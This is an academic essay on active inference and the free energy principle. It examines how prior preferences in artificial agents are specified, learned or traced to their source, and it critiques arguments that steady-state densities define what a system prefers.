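Klein concludes that predictive coding's solutions are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable, and that the free energy principle avoids both problems only by becoming an idealisation that is literally false of the world. Real organisms could still embody motivation in many ways consistent with that idealisation. In *Predictive Processing*, a letter responding to Sun and Firestone, Klein (2020) adds that capturing a behaviour mathematically does not show that one has found its mechanism.

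### Two distributions

Klein's dilemma arises because a single expectation has to serve as both prediction and preference. Models that score policies by expected free energy use a separate distribution for each. The agent's predictions come from tables A and B, and its preferences, P*(o), are in table C. The overheated animal can then believe that it is at 38.6 °C and still prefer 37 °C. Junker and colleagues date this separation to a 2015 paper by Friston and others. They call the theory without a separate preference distribution "optimistic" predictive processing and the theory with one "preference" predictive processing, and they think both sides of the dark-room debate have conflated the two.

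They illustrate the difference with an agent that prefers to see red and lives where everything is blue. Suppose P*(red) is 0.9 and the agent starts as if it had seen each colour once. After 98 observations, all blue, it predicts blue with a probability of 0.99, and P*(red) is still 0.9. Then a door opens onto a place where red appears at random half the time. Staying scores 2.28 and leaving scores 1.20, and lower scores are better, so the agent leaves about three times in four.

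If the agent had revised its preference by the same rule as its prediction, P*(red) would have fallen to 0.01. Staying would score 0.06 and leaving 2.31, and the agent would leave only one time in ten. It would have learned to like the blue room, which is the dark room problem again. In 2021, Noor Sajid and others built agents that learn their preferences from the outcomes they meet most often. Junker and colleagues report that when such an agent ran into obstacles more often than it reached the goal, it came to seek out the obstacles.

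Writing a reward as a probability doesn't make it a belief in the ordinary sense, since anyone can turn a list of rewards into a distribution like P*(o). If being fed has a reward of 2.2 and being hungry a reward of 0, raising *e* to each number and dividing by the total gives the 0.9 and 0.1 of the orchard example. There is still some reason to call P*(o) a belief, because the logarithms of probabilities come in the same units as information, so an agent can weigh food against knowledge.

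Junker and colleagues make a related point about the word "belief". In Bayesian statistics, it means any probability distribution over states, and the direction of fit of such a distribution depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Evidence ought to correct an ordinary belief, but seeing blue in 98 looks gives the agent no reason to stop preferring red.

A defender could say that P*(o) is a belief about what kind of creature the agent is, and so about which states such creatures usually occupy. Evidence could then show this belief to be false, but only if the preferred states are the ones such creatures occupy most often.

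### A smoker who wants not to smoke

The three verdicts on preferences differ in the case of a smoker who is going out tonight, expects to smoke and wants not to. Sun and Firestone's rejoinder includes a similar case, in which someone predicts that they will drink too much and asks friends to keep an eye on them.

In *Beyond desire?* (2019), Clark argues that predictions can also fill the role of desires, and that some predictions "become positioned" to bring about actions.

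A crude version of this view fails the test. The smoker predicts smoking, so smoking would remove the error, which implies that friends who have heard the prediction should help the smoker to smoke. Clark could give a better answer, that the smoker has both a forecast of smoking that plays no part in controlling the body and a prediction of a smoke-free evening that does. This describes the case correctly, but only by separating a state that tracks what will probably happen from a state that pushes the smoker towards what they want. A Humean would call the first a belief and the second a desire. Clark could still be right that the brain builds both from the same kind of signal.

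The case gets harder for Clark if the smoker has been trying to quit for ten years. By then the smoker has strong evidence that smoke-free evenings don't happen. According to *Controlled Optimism*, the expectation of a smoke-free evening should lose precision and turn into a belief, as the child's view of her maths did. Some smokers do stop wanting to quit, but others still want to after repeated failures, and Clark would need to explain what keeps the precision high in their case.

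In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) address the worry that the mathematics of active inference has no term for desire. They distinguish active inference from earlier predictive coding models and argue that some terms in expected free energy function as desires.

In active inference, a smoker can expect to smoke and prefer not to without contradiction. Suppose the smoker's prior preference P*(smoking) is 0.1. Many active inference models also include a habit term, which multiplies each policy's $e^{-G}$ by a weight for how habitual the policy is. If lighting up has a weight of 0.95 and abstaining has 0.05, the products are 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The model therefore predicts smoking with a probability of 0.68.

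The expectation even gives the smoker a reason to take precautions. Suppose leaving the cigarettes at home would cut the probability of smoking from 0.68 to 0.3. On preferences alone, taking the cigarettes scores 1.60 and leaving them scores 0.76, where lower is better, so the smoker leaves them behind about seven times in ten. It is hard to see why anyone would do this in a theory where predictions fulfil themselves.

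The model's terms only partly match what we ordinarily call beliefs and desires. The habit term is neither a belief about the evening nor a preference about how it should go. The model would represent a craving as another preference, for relief, and nothing in the mathematics would identify the wish to quit as more truly the smoker's own.

Junker and colleagues agree that these models contain something that works as a desire, provided that the models revise their preferences and beliefs by different rules. In the optimistic version of the theory, a single expectation about smoking tonight would have to be both 0.68 and 0.1. The preference version can hold both numbers, so a mind of that kind can be Humean if it meets this condition. If the smoker learned preferences as Sajid's agents do, every cigarette would raise P*(smoking), and the wish to quit would fade simply because the smoker kept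 failing. A doctor's warning, by contrast, could quickly strengthen the wish while hardly changing the forecast for tonight.

Junker and colleagues think that preferences cannot follow ordinary Bayesian updating. If they are right, the theory can no longer explain the whole mind by one process of revising predictions. Theirs is the most useful of the three verdicts because anyone can apply it to a particular model by checking whether a run of disappointing outcomes changes P*(o).

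Some proponents of the free energy principle would deny that any system has desires. Friston has defended a "desert landscape" view, on which there are no goals or rewards as such, only systems that appear to model and predict their surroundings. Junker and colleagues reply that this doesn't follow if the principle only redescribes systems *as if* they minimised free energy. Rocks, oil drops and people could all fit that description and still work by very different mechanisms, some of which might include desires.

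It takes little for a system to have a desire in this functional sense. Junker and colleagues identify preferred outcomes as those that the agent uses as a benchmark for choosing what to do and that are independent of its beliefs about its surroundings. A thermostat's setting comes close to meeting both conditions, since it determines when the boiler comes on and stays the same even if the rooms are cold for a week. But it is the householder who chose the setting, not the thermostat, who wants the room warm.

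## Finding out who chose an artificial agent's preferences

Finding out who chose an active inference agent's prior preferences, P*(o), can take several steps. A designer may have typed them in by hand, computed them from the reward signal of an existing task, or fitted them to recordings of an expert. The agent may also have learned them from its own experience. Each method leaves some decisions to the designer and can produce an agent that pursues something nobody intended.

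### Preferences typed in by hand

A designer who writes an agent's preferences by hand can point to the line of code that sets them, so this may seem the simplest case. But once the designer has decided that the agent should reach a certain place, they still have to decide how strongly it should prefer that place and whether to tell it anything about the way there. Filippo Torresan, Ryota Kanai and Manuel Baltieri tested the effects of these two decisions in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*.

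Their world was a three-by-three grid of tiles with no obstacles. Each agent started in the top left corner, and its goal was the bottom right. It could always see which tile it was on, but it had to learn where its four possible moves led. It kept no record of its moves, so it had to infer from the tiles it had visited which sequence it had probably followed. An episode lasted five steps including the start, so an agent made four moves and had 256 possible policies. Only six of these reach the goal, each with two moves down and two moves right.

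A *hard* preference put nearly all the probability on a single tile, while a *soft* one spread it out, with more on the tiles closer to the target. Some agents also had intermediate goals: the designers wrote a separate preference distribution for each step, and these traced a route to the corner. The other agents had the same distribution, centred on the corner, at every step. The team trained 10 agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

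| Preferences | How the agents did |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All 10 reached the goal in every episode from the 8th onward |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Learned more slowly, and some agents still missed the goal in several episodes after the 17th |
| Hard, without intermediate goals | Improved, dropped sharply around the 50th episode, then recovered to at least 60 per cent success in most episodes |
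| Soft, without intermediate goals | The same pattern, with a deeper drop but slightly more success overall |

The difference between the last two rows is small. Agents with soft preferences spent 15 per cent of their steps on the goal tile, and agents with hard preferences spent 14.2 per cent. The maximum possible was 20 per cent, because the goal is four moves away.

The most successful agents learned the least about the grid because they settled on one of the six routes and rarely found out where other moves led. The agents without intermediate goals tried many sequences of moves, discovered all six routes and ended with a more accurate model of the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if a path became blocked, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

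Experience cannot change what an agent of this kind prefers, because the numbers in P*(o) stay as the designer wrote them. The agent can still do things the designer did not want, and the drop around the 50th episode is an example.

### Why an untried policy can look good

At some points in training, the agents without intermediate goals gave better scores to policies that miss the goal than to policies that reach it. The risk term of G, which compares the tiles an agent predicts with the tiles it prefers, caused this.

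Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hard preference assigns a probability of 0.92 to the goal tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. If the agent is certain that a step will put it on a particular wrong tile, the risk for that step is −ln 0.01, or 4.61. If it has no idea where the step will put it, and so gives each tile a probability of one ninth, the average penalty is 4.10. Risk also subtracts the entropy of the prediction, 2.20, which leaves 1.91.

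Suppose the agent is choosing between two policies of four moves each. One is a route to the goal that it knows well. This route crosses three other tiles before reaching the goal, so its risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08, or 13.9. The other is a sequence that the agent has never tried and can predict nothing about, and its risk is 4 × 1.91, or 7.6. Lower risk is better, so this term favors the untried sequence over the route that reaches the goal.

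Hard intermediate goals, which set one preferred tile that changes with each step, remove the problem. The known route matches the preferred tile every time, for a total risk of about 0.33. Soft intermediate goals, which spread the preference over several tiles, don't work as well. Moves in this grid have certain results, so each prediction puts all its probability on one tile and can never match a spread preference. All the policies therefore ended up with similar risks, between 2 and 4.

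Two other parts of the design limited the damage. When an agent cannot predict where a policy leads, that policy also gets a high variational free energy, which makes the agent less likely to choose it. And at each step, the agents added up the probabilities of the policies that called for each move, then made the move with the largest total. Six good policies that agree on moving right or down can therefore outweigh a bad one that is more probable than any of them. When an agent does try one of the deceptive policies, it learns where that policy leads, so the error tends to correct itself. Torresan and colleagues describe this as a drive to explore that comes from the risk term, in addition to the terms of G that are meant to reward exploring.

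They conclude that specifying preferences amounts to designing a reward function. A hard preference corresponds to a reward given only at the goal, and a soft one to small rewards given in many places. Intermediate goals correspond to *reward shaping*, which means rewarding an agent for progress toward the goal.

### Preferences computed from a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as possible of a numerical reward. Designers of active inference agents often take a task that somebody built for reinforcement learning and turn its rewards into preferences. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when the two kinds of agent will choose the same actions. They write the preferences as a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from physics that makes states of lower energy more probable.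 Here a high reward plays the part of a low energy:

$$P^*(o) = \frac{e^{\beta R(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\beta R(o')}}$$

R(o) is the reward for an outcome, and β, which the designer chooses, sets how strongly rewards affect preferences. With β at 1, this is the conversion used earlier for the animal in the clearing, which turned rewards of 2.2 for being fed and 0 for being hungry into preferences of 0.9 and 0.1. If the reward for being fed is only 1, a β of 2.2 gives the same preferences.

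A preference distribution can also be converted back into rewards. The logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by 2.2, which must equal β times the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 5 and 3 with a β of 1.1 would also fit. A preference distribution therefore always corresponds to some reward function, but no one can tell from the distribution alone which rewards the designer started from, or whether there were any.

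Converting the numbers does not by itself make the two agents behave alike. Take an animal that can always tell whether it is fed, so that ambiguity is zero and G is just the risk. One policy feeds it for certain and another feeds it nine times in ten. An agent that maximises reward takes the certain meal. With P*(fed) at 0.9, the certain meal has a G of 0.11, while the gamble has a G of zero because its outcomes match the preferences, so the active inference agent favours the gamble. Doubling β raises P*(fed) to 0.988. The certain meal then has a G of 0.01 and the gamble 0.13, so both agents favour the certain meal.

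Da Costa and colleagues prove in general that, as β grows without limit, a policy with the lowest G always has the highest expected reward. When several policies tie for the highest expected reward, the one with the lowest G leaves the most varied futures open. They describe this as keeping options open, and it comes from the same entropy term that made untried policies look good in the grid. That term lowers G by the same amount whether an agent has many options or doesn't know where it is going.

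The proof assumes that the agent already knows how the world works and what is rewarded, and that it infers its situation exactly. Even then, the standard method, which scores fixed sequences of actions, is guaranteed to find the best action only when it plans one step ahead. Sophisticated inference finds it over any finite number of steps. Real agents meet these conditions only approximately, and G also assigns value to information in a way that a plain reward function doesn't. So the equivalence holds better for the preferences themselves than for everything an agent does with them. That is enough to answer who chose them, because if a reward function comes from outside the agent, so do the preferences computed from it.

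Another common method treats the reward as something the agent observes. The designer makes a high reading the preferred observation, and the agent learns by counting which states produce it. If the agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for a lever, and the lever then gives a reward on eight of ten pulls, the agent estimates the chance of reward at 9/12, or 0.75. Researchers sometimes call this reward learning, but the agent learns only where the reward is, because the designer set its preference for the reward from the start. Since the agent prefers the reading, it will also seek anything else that produces a high one, such as a lever with a faulty counter, even if the designer cared about what the reading was supposed to measure.

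### Preferences copied from an expert

Some goals are hard to write down. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, a weak car starts in a valley and must reach the top of one slope. It has to back away from the goal first to build up speed, so a designer who writes a preference for being near the top and applies it at every step penalises the one manoeuvre that works. The designer could write a different preference for each situation, but that requires knowing the solution.

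Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, took the preferences from an expert's behaviour. They trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from expert runs to predict the expert's next observation from the current one, and used that prediction as the preference distribution. In the valley, the learning agent prefers to see whatever an expert in its position would have seen a moment later, which early on is the car rolling backwards. The reward for each step is the logarithm of this preference plus a bonus for information, and an ordinary reinforcement learning program learns to maximise it.

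They tried this on MountainCar and two other classic control problems, averaging each result over 50 runs. On MountainCar, agents with a single hand-written preference learned very little, while agents with preferences copied from the expert learned the task. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, agents with the hand-written preference also learned the task, but more slowly. On Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed pendulum upwards, they didn't test a hand-written preference because it was unclear what it should be. The information bonus made little difference on any of the three problems.

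Copied preferences also did better on MountainCar and CartPole than an established method that infers a reward function from expert behaviour. Training an agent to copy the expert's actions did about as well on MountainCar and better on CartPole. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the problems were simple and learning was unstable. Still, the experiments show that an agent can acquire usable preferences that nobody wrote out, even for a task where the obvious hand-written ones fail.

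The designer still decides which expert to copy, what the agent can observe, and that the outcomes the expert produced are worth producing. The last decision is the weak point, since the network learns what the expert would see next, not the expert's goal. For example, an expert might walk to the orchard by way of the stream nine times in ten because a fence used to block the direct path. Even with the fence gone, an agent trained on those walks will prefer to be at the stream, giving that observation a probability of about 0.9. It has learned the detour along with the goal and cannot tell them apart.

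### Preferences learned from what has happened

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, used neither an expert nor a reward. Their agents begin with no preference among states or outcomes. After each episode, an agent updates a running count of how often it has met each kind of state or outcome, and its new preferences are proportional to the counts.

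Suppose an agent distinguishes four kinds of tile and starts with a count of 1 for each. In an episode of 50 steps it spends 45 on plain ice, 3 in holes, 1 on a halfway tile and 1 at the goal. If each step adds 1, the counts become 46, 4, 2 and 2. P*(plain ice) is now 0.85, and the agent prefers holes to the goal by two to one. In each later episode, its current preferences influence where it goes, and the tiles it visits update those preferences again.

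The experiments used this rule in FrozenLake, a grid of ice tiles with holes and a goal. The usual version gives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.25 for a hole. Sajid's team removed these rewards and penalties and added a halfway tile. The agents first learned how the world worked. The team then froze that knowledge, so that only the preferences could change, and ran 10 agents for 50 episodes of 50 steps. The map stayed the same in one condition and changed every 40, 20, 10 or 1 steps in the others.

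The team measured exploration by how much an agent's path differed between episodes. Some agents formed preferences over 64 categories of state that their own neural networks distinguished. With a fixed map, these agents stayed in a small patch, kept meeting the same few states and grew more confident that they preferred them. When the map changed every 20 steps, their paths varied most, because they kept meeting new states and never settled on a favourite. When the map changed at every step, they explored less. They acquired two favourite locations and went to whichever was closer to their starting point, ignoring the changing tiles.

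Agents always started from the same place on the fixed map but somewhere new in each episode on the changing maps. This alone would make their paths differ, which weakens the comparison between fixed and changing maps. The different starts don't affect the fall in exploration between the moderately and the constantly changing maps, since starts varied on both.

Other agents formed preferences over types of tile. Most of the map was plain ice, so they mostly came to prefer it, however often the map changed. Some favoured the halfway tile over plain ice.

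In a second world, TileWorld, three agents saw a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. They came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and an agent that started beside a wall often stayed there, looking at it. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the walls accumulated counts, how few different views the room offered, and how well the agents could predict them. The dark room problem recurs here, and the agent has no hand-written expectation of food or company that could make it leave.

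In a further experiment on FrozenLake, forgetting helped five agents replace old preferences with new ones and keep exploring, even with a fixed map. The agents discarded their accumulated counts as they went, keeping only about the last five episodes' worth.

The designer no longer chooses what the agent prefers, but still chooses how it forms preferences: the categories it counts, how much each encounter adds, whether it forgets, and the environment it is in while counting. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that removing the reward also removes the designer's only clear way to control the agent, and they advise against the method for something like a self-driving car unless people supervise which preferences it forms.

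### A concern or a habit?

Calling the wall-gazing a habit can mislead, because "habit" usually means a tendency to repeat an *action* regardless of what it now leads to. Someone who turns towards the old office on the first morning of a new job is acting from habit. The smoker's habit term worked the same way, since it favoured lighting up whatever the consequences. Sajid and colleagues, however, speak of habits that can conflict with a person's objective goals, and mention kleptomania.

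The FrozenLake agents don't repeat actions in this way. An agent with two favourite locations plans a path to whichever is nearer to its starting point. If a barrier blocked that path and the agent's model included the barrier, it would plan another route. The agent also scores policies against its learned preference, so the preference has part of the functional role of a desire.

An agent that learns its preferences by counting outcomes lacks the other part. It fails Junker and colleagues' test because a run of disappointing outcomes changes what it prefers. A commuter who has spent ten years on crowded trains may well expect a crowd tomorrow, but that doesn't make them want one. The agent would want one, because its rule cannot treat a frequent outcome as bad.

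People grow fond of what is familiar, such as the town they grew up in, and nobody doubts that this fondness is a real concern. So learning to like something by exposure can't be what disqualifies the agent. But exposure is only one influence on people, and others can outweigh it. Someone can grow up in a town, know every street and be desperate to leave. In these agents, nothing competes with the count of past outcomes except a general bonus for information, which favours whatever is uncertain, good or bad. They acquire a habit at the level of outcomes, a settled tendency to bring about, by planning, what has usually happened. I would call it a concern only if something other than frequency could correct it.

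### Tracing a preference to its source

The name of the method is a poor guide to where a particular agent's preferences came from. It is better to start from the preferences and trace them back to their source.

1. List every quantity that makes the agent favour some outcomes over others. P*(o) is the obvious one, but the list may also include different preferences for different steps, a habit term, a rule that raises precision for certain signals, and even "no preference", which a designer can implement in ways that lead to different choices.
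2. For each one, find out what last set its value: a person, a formula applied to a reward, a network trained on recordings, or a running count.
3. Ask the same question of that source, and continue until the trail reaches either a decision that someone made or a circumstance that nobody decided.
4. Check the trail by changing the supposed source and running the agent again. If the preferences really came from the expert, a different expert should produce different preferences. If they stay the same, the trail is wrong or incomplete.
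5. Find out what can change the preference now that the agent is running, and whether any of it is under the agent's control.

Shin's car got its preference for rolling backwards from a neural network, which learned it from an expert program in a public collection of agents trained by reinforcement learning. The standard MountainCar reward subtracts one point for every step until the car arrives. So the preference goes back past the expert to whoever decided to penalise delay.

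In TileWorld, by contrast, the agents' preference for grey walls came from counts, which depended on the size of the room, the colour of its walls and where the agents happened to start. The designers made the room but did not decide that an agent should like walls. One could test whether the room was responsible by painting the walls or adding more tiles and checking whether the agents' preferences changed.

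An agent can evaluate its own behaviour even if a designer chose its preferences. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish this ability from having standards of one's own. A thermostat checks itself against a target that someone else set. A reinforcement learning agent can judge whole stretches of behaviour by their delayed results, but its reward function still comes from outside. They place active inference a little closer to full autonomy, among approaches whose standards emerge more from the agent's own interaction with the world, but think it still falls short.

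That placement is too generous to agents with hand-written or reward-derived preferences. Rafiee and Sutton base it on the agent minimising expected surprise, but the surprise that matters for choosing actions is relative to P*(o), which somebody else wrote in these agents. The placement fits Sajid's agents better, since their standards come from their own interaction with the world.

Those agents also show that where a preference came from does not determine whose it is. Nobody gave them their liking for walls, yet it is hard to see how walls matter to them. People get many of their preferences from parents, teachers and evolution, and these are still their own. A daughter who took up the violin because her father insisted may come to love it herself.

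Knowing that a preference came from outside the agent shows who can answer for it and who could change it. It also affects what the agent's behavior is evidence for. If a designer set the preference for "fed" to 0.9, that number would produce the agent's steady pursuit of food, so the pursuit gives no further reason to think that food matters to the agent, and a claim that it does needs other evidence.

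We can look at what happens when someone changes the preference. If a programmer swapped the two food preferences overnight, the animal in the clearing would avoid the orchard in the morning, and its model would not represent the change as a loss. The agents in these experiments don't represent their own preferences as things that could change, so they can't plan to keep or get rid of one. A person whose love of music vanished overnight would still have the violin and the friends from the orchestra, would remember having loved music, and would probably go to a doctor.

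## Testing whether preferred states define what a system is

If a programmer replaced the food preferences of the simulated animal in the clearing, the same program would still be running. Friston and Hohwy have argued that living things are different. On their account, keeping warm and fed is part of what it is to be a fox, not a preference added to it. If they are right, the fox's preferences come from the fox itself.

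The argument relies on the *steady-state density*, the probability of finding a system in each of its states over the long run. Suppose a lizard is always either in the sun or in the shade. In any hour, if it is in the shade, it moves into the sun with probability 0.3, and if it is in the sun, it moves into the shade with probability 0.1. Wherever it starts, it ends up spending three-quarters of its time in the sun, because moves in the two directions then balance (0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25 × 0.3). Its steady-state density is therefore 0.75 for sun and 0.25 for shade, which gives surprisals of 0.29 and 1.39. Anyone could estimate these numbers by watching the lizard for long enough, without knowing what it wanted.

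### From persisting to preferring

The argument has six steps.

1. Anything that persists as a distinct thing keeps returning to a limited set of states. A fox is warm, fed and on land day after day, and is hardly ever frozen or under water.
2. Because it keeps returning to them, it has a steady-state density, which gives those states a high probability and all others a low one.
3. Things of different kinds have different densities, so a thing's probable states are the ones characteristic of its kind.
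4. A Markov blanket separates the thing from its surroundings. Its internal states and its actions tend, on average, towards its more probable states, so it appears to infer what is outside and to act so as to stay as it is.
5. The less surprising its states are under a model of that kind of thing, the more evidence they provide for the model. By keeping to its probable states, the thing gathers evidence for its own existence.
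6. Its probable states are therefore the ones it prefers, and being in them is what it is.

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, gave a heuristic proof of the first four steps. He argued that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy. This reversed the usual argument until then, which was that living things must minimise free energy because systems that fail to do so cannot last. The last two steps come from Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, which equates the steady-state density with prior preferences.

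Step 5 is called *self-evidencing*, a term that Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), took from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. For example, someone sees a footprint in the snow and concludes that a burglar has been there. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is the evidence for the burglar. This circularity is harmless unless someone doubts the evidence, for instance by suggesting that hoaxers made the footprint. Hohwy thinks the brain's model is related to its sensory input in the same way, so any input the model explains is evidence that the agent exists.

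The conclusion would make preferences the system's own in a strong sense. A fox whose probable states became those of a trout would no longer be a fox, rather than a fox with different preferences. The same probability density would describe what the fox is and guide what it does. Hohwy has since extended the argument to volition, consciousness and meaning in life. In *The self-evidencing agent* (2026), he accepts that the argument is only as strong as each of its steps.

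### What the density adds to the movement

Step 4 is easiest to check with a single quantity. Suppose an animal's body temperature drifts back towards 37 °C at a rate of half the gap per hour, while random disturbances push it up and down. At 39 °C it is therefore cooling at 1 °C an hour. Over a long time its temperatures form a bell curve around 37 °C. If the variance of that curve is 0.25, surprisal at 39 °C rises at a rate of 8 per degree. Multiplying that slope by 0.125, the strength of the disturbances, also gives 1 °C an hour, so the cooling is the same thing as a descent towards lower surprisal.

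Friston proves a more general result, in which the system can also circulate among equally probable states. He compares the resulting movement to climbing a mountain by a winding path.

In the example, though, the density came from the drift. If a brain injury made the animal's temperature settle at 41 °C, its density would centre on 41 °C, and by step 6 the animal would prefer 41 °C. The density describes where the animal's physiology takes it, so it cannot also explain why the physiology takes it there.

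Friston's simulation of a "primordial soup" gives step 4 some support. Small moving elements, each affecting only its neighbours, formed a cluster with a Markov blanket around its interior. The cluster kept its arrangement for the 512 seconds of the test. When Friston prevented the sensory, active or internal elements from influencing their neighbours, the cluster broke up. Its persistence therefore depended on its own activity, but the simulation does not show whether the cluster preferred to hold together.

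### Frequent and unwanted

Suppose someone with a chronic illness is in pain 70 per cent of the time. Pain then has a surprisal of 0.36, and being free of pain has a surprisal of 1.20. If probable states are preferred states, the person prefers pain. Now suppose a tablet would certainly stop the pain, which would certainly continue without it. On preferences alone, taking the tablet scores 1.20 and leaving it scores 0.36. Lower scores are better, so the person would turn the tablet down seven times in ten.

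If a doctor persuaded the person to take the tablets anyway, and pain fell to 10 per cent of the time, the person would only then come to prefer being free of it, whereas real patients want relief before they get it.

A steady-state density also leaves out how a creature moves between its states. Suppose each hour one person has a 3 per cent chance of relief when in pain and a 7 per cent chance of relapse when free of it. For another person the chances are 30 and 70 per cent. Both are in pain 70 per cent of the time, but the first person's bouts last 33 hours on average and the second person's last about three. The density doesn't show whether either is struggling to get out of the state they are usually in.

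The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg describes the relevant distribution as covering the states that an agent typically frequents *and has to frequent*. *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'* (2017) uses the example of body temperature, where the two coincide because a person who was often at 10 °C would be dead. The distribution carries some information about needs, since no creature can spend long in states that kill it. But this shows only which states a creature can survive, and people can survive years of pain.

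But animals work hard to reach some rare states. If a salmon lives for 1,400 days and spends seven of them spawning, spawning has a probability of 0.005 and a surprisal of 5.3 nats. If a state's frequency determines how preferred it is, the salmon swims hundreds of miles upriver to reach one of its least preferred states.

Step 5 has a similar gap, which Bruineberg illustrates with someone standing under a scalding shower. "I am standing under a shower that is too hot" explains the sensations well, and any experiment would confirm it. It is a good self-evidencing explanation in Hempel's sense, yet the person turns the tap down. Bruineberg concludes that the brain would have to be a "crooked scientist", committed beforehand to the theory that its owner is alive and prepared to manipulate the world until the data fit. In the same way, every twinge is good evidence for "I am someone in chronic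 pain". Gathering evidence for a model explains why the person turns the tap down only if something has already determined which model they are trying to confirm.

### Lives that do not stay the same

The steady-state density relies on the assumption that, over a long enough period, the proportion of time a system spends in a state equals the chance of finding it there at a random moment. Mathematicians call this property *ergodicity*, and the lizard has it. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* treats ergodicity as a basic property of organisms, on the grounds that living means revisiting some characteristic states.

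Animals also die and do not return to being alive. If an animal has one chance in a thousand of dying each day, it has a 37 per cent chance of being alive after 1,000 days and about a 0.005 per cent chance after 10,000. Taken literally, its steady state is death. A defender can reasonably reply that a dead animal is no longer the system in question, and count only the time it is alive.

The remaining cases are growth, ageing and metamorphosis. Suppose a butterfly spends 30 days as a caterpillar, 10 as a pupa and 15 as an adult. Over its whole life, being a caterpillar has a surprisal of 0.61 and being an adult has a surprisal of 1.30, so the adult form is less characteristic of it. It would be odd to conclude that the adult would rather be a caterpillar, and it can't become one again.

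Friston acknowledges that real systems are only locally ergodic, over the timescale of a body's life, and restricts the 2013 treatment to processes that unfold over seconds to hours. A shorter window solves the problem of the butterfly, since an observer who starts counting when it leaves the pupa will find a density suited to adults. But someone has to choose the window, and a window of one week makes fever a characteristic state of a person with flu. To exclude weeks of illness, the observer must already know which states are healthy, which is what the density was supposed to determine.

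### The density that the modeller writes down

In working models, the modeller writes down a steady-state density and derives the system's dynamics from it, rather than deriving the density from the dynamics. Friston openly calls this a "pragmatic move", and it is a sensible way to build an agent. However, the argument for ownership needs the density to come from the system, and the P*(o) in a simulation comes from the modeller.

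Even in a simple model, a system's preferred probability of being in a state can differ from how often it is in that state. The animal in the clearing had a preference of 0.9 for being fed, but with the resulting choice probabilities it is fed on only 53 per cent of its walks. Suppose the modeller now applies step 6 literally, replaces 0.9 with the measured 0.53, lets the animal choose again, and repeats.

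| Round | Preference for being fed | How often the animal is then fed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Each time the preference falls, the orchard attracts the animal less, so the animal eats less often and the preference falls again. The two numbers become equal when the animal is fed on about one walk in forty. Its preferences then match its steady-state density, but a real animal would have starved long before.

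The example of the invented animal shows that a creature's preferences need not match its density, although it can't rule out that some creatures' preferences do. In step 6, Friston treats the two as the same thing. In the first round, the animal stayed fed because what it preferred differed from what usually happened to it.

### Counterexamples in simple systems

Mathematicians and physicists have also questioned whether steps 2 to 4 follow even for systems that settle into a steady state. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, tested these steps on *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes*. In these systems, several quantities influence one another linearly, random noise disturbs them, and they tend to return to a resting value. The body temperature example is the simplest case, with a single quantity. The steady-state densities of such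 systems have exact formulas, so a general theorem about persisting things ought to hold for them.

Biehl and colleagues found that different papers define a Markov blanket in different ways. The 2013 paper defines it by influence, meaning that internal and external states affect each other only through the sensory and active states. Later papers define it statistically, meaning that once someone knows the current sensory and active states, the internal states give no further information about the external ones. Biehl and colleagues give examples that satisfy each definition but not the other.

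A system with memory can have a blanket under one definition but not the other. Suppose a fox heard a vole rustle a minute ago. The fox's ears now register nothing and its muscles are still, but its brain is on alert and the vole is still in the grass. The vole and the brain affect each other only through the fox's ears and muscles, so the blanket exists in the first sense. It doesn't exist in the second, because the alert brain is evidence of a vole even when we know that the ears register nothing.

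Biehl and colleagues also found a counterexample to the central lemma of the 2013 proof. Friston claimed that the internal states always correspond to some belief about the outside world, and that the system's movement reduces the free energy of that belief. For some of these simple systems, no such belief exists if it must depend on the internal states alone. If it may also depend on the sensory and active states, the lemma becomes trivially true, because one can define the belief as the correct Bayesian answer. Friston also inferred that the difference between the belief and the correct answer is zero from the fact that its slope is zero, which does not follow, because a nonzero quantity can also have zero slope.

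Later versions avoid some of these problems by assuming that certain circulating flows do not cross the blanket. Biehl and colleagues show that this assumption and the original definition together arrange the four sets of states in a chain. The fox's ears could then affect its brain only through its muscles, and its muscles could affect the vole only through its ears. "Sensory" and "active" are probably no longer the right words for these states.

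Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often a system meets both required conditions, a statistical blanket and no circulating flows across it. In noisy linear systems that were weakly coupled and, like living things, away from equilibrium, the two conditions occurred together only in a very narrow range of parameters. The systems that met both lacked the asymmetries between perception and action that Aguilera and colleagues expect of living things. They think stronger or nonlinear couplings would make the conditions harder to meet.

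Their other objection applies even when the conditions hold. The theory describes a system's average movement across all the times its blanket is in a given state, and the system may not move that way on any one of them. Suppose that half the time an animal's temperature reaches 38 °C, it has just started running and is warming by 1 degree an hour, and the other half it has just stopped and is cooling at the same rate. The average change at 38 °C is zero, which is wrong in both cases. We need the animal's history to predict what it will do next, and averaging removes that history. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the claim that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, from which we can predict little about what any particular organism will do.

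Biehl and colleagues say their criticisms do not affect approaches that assume an agent that minimises free energy, as the simulated forager's designers did. These approaches also assume the agent's preferences. The criticisms do damage the attempt to derive preferences from persistence alone, although Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the newer derivations can be repaired.

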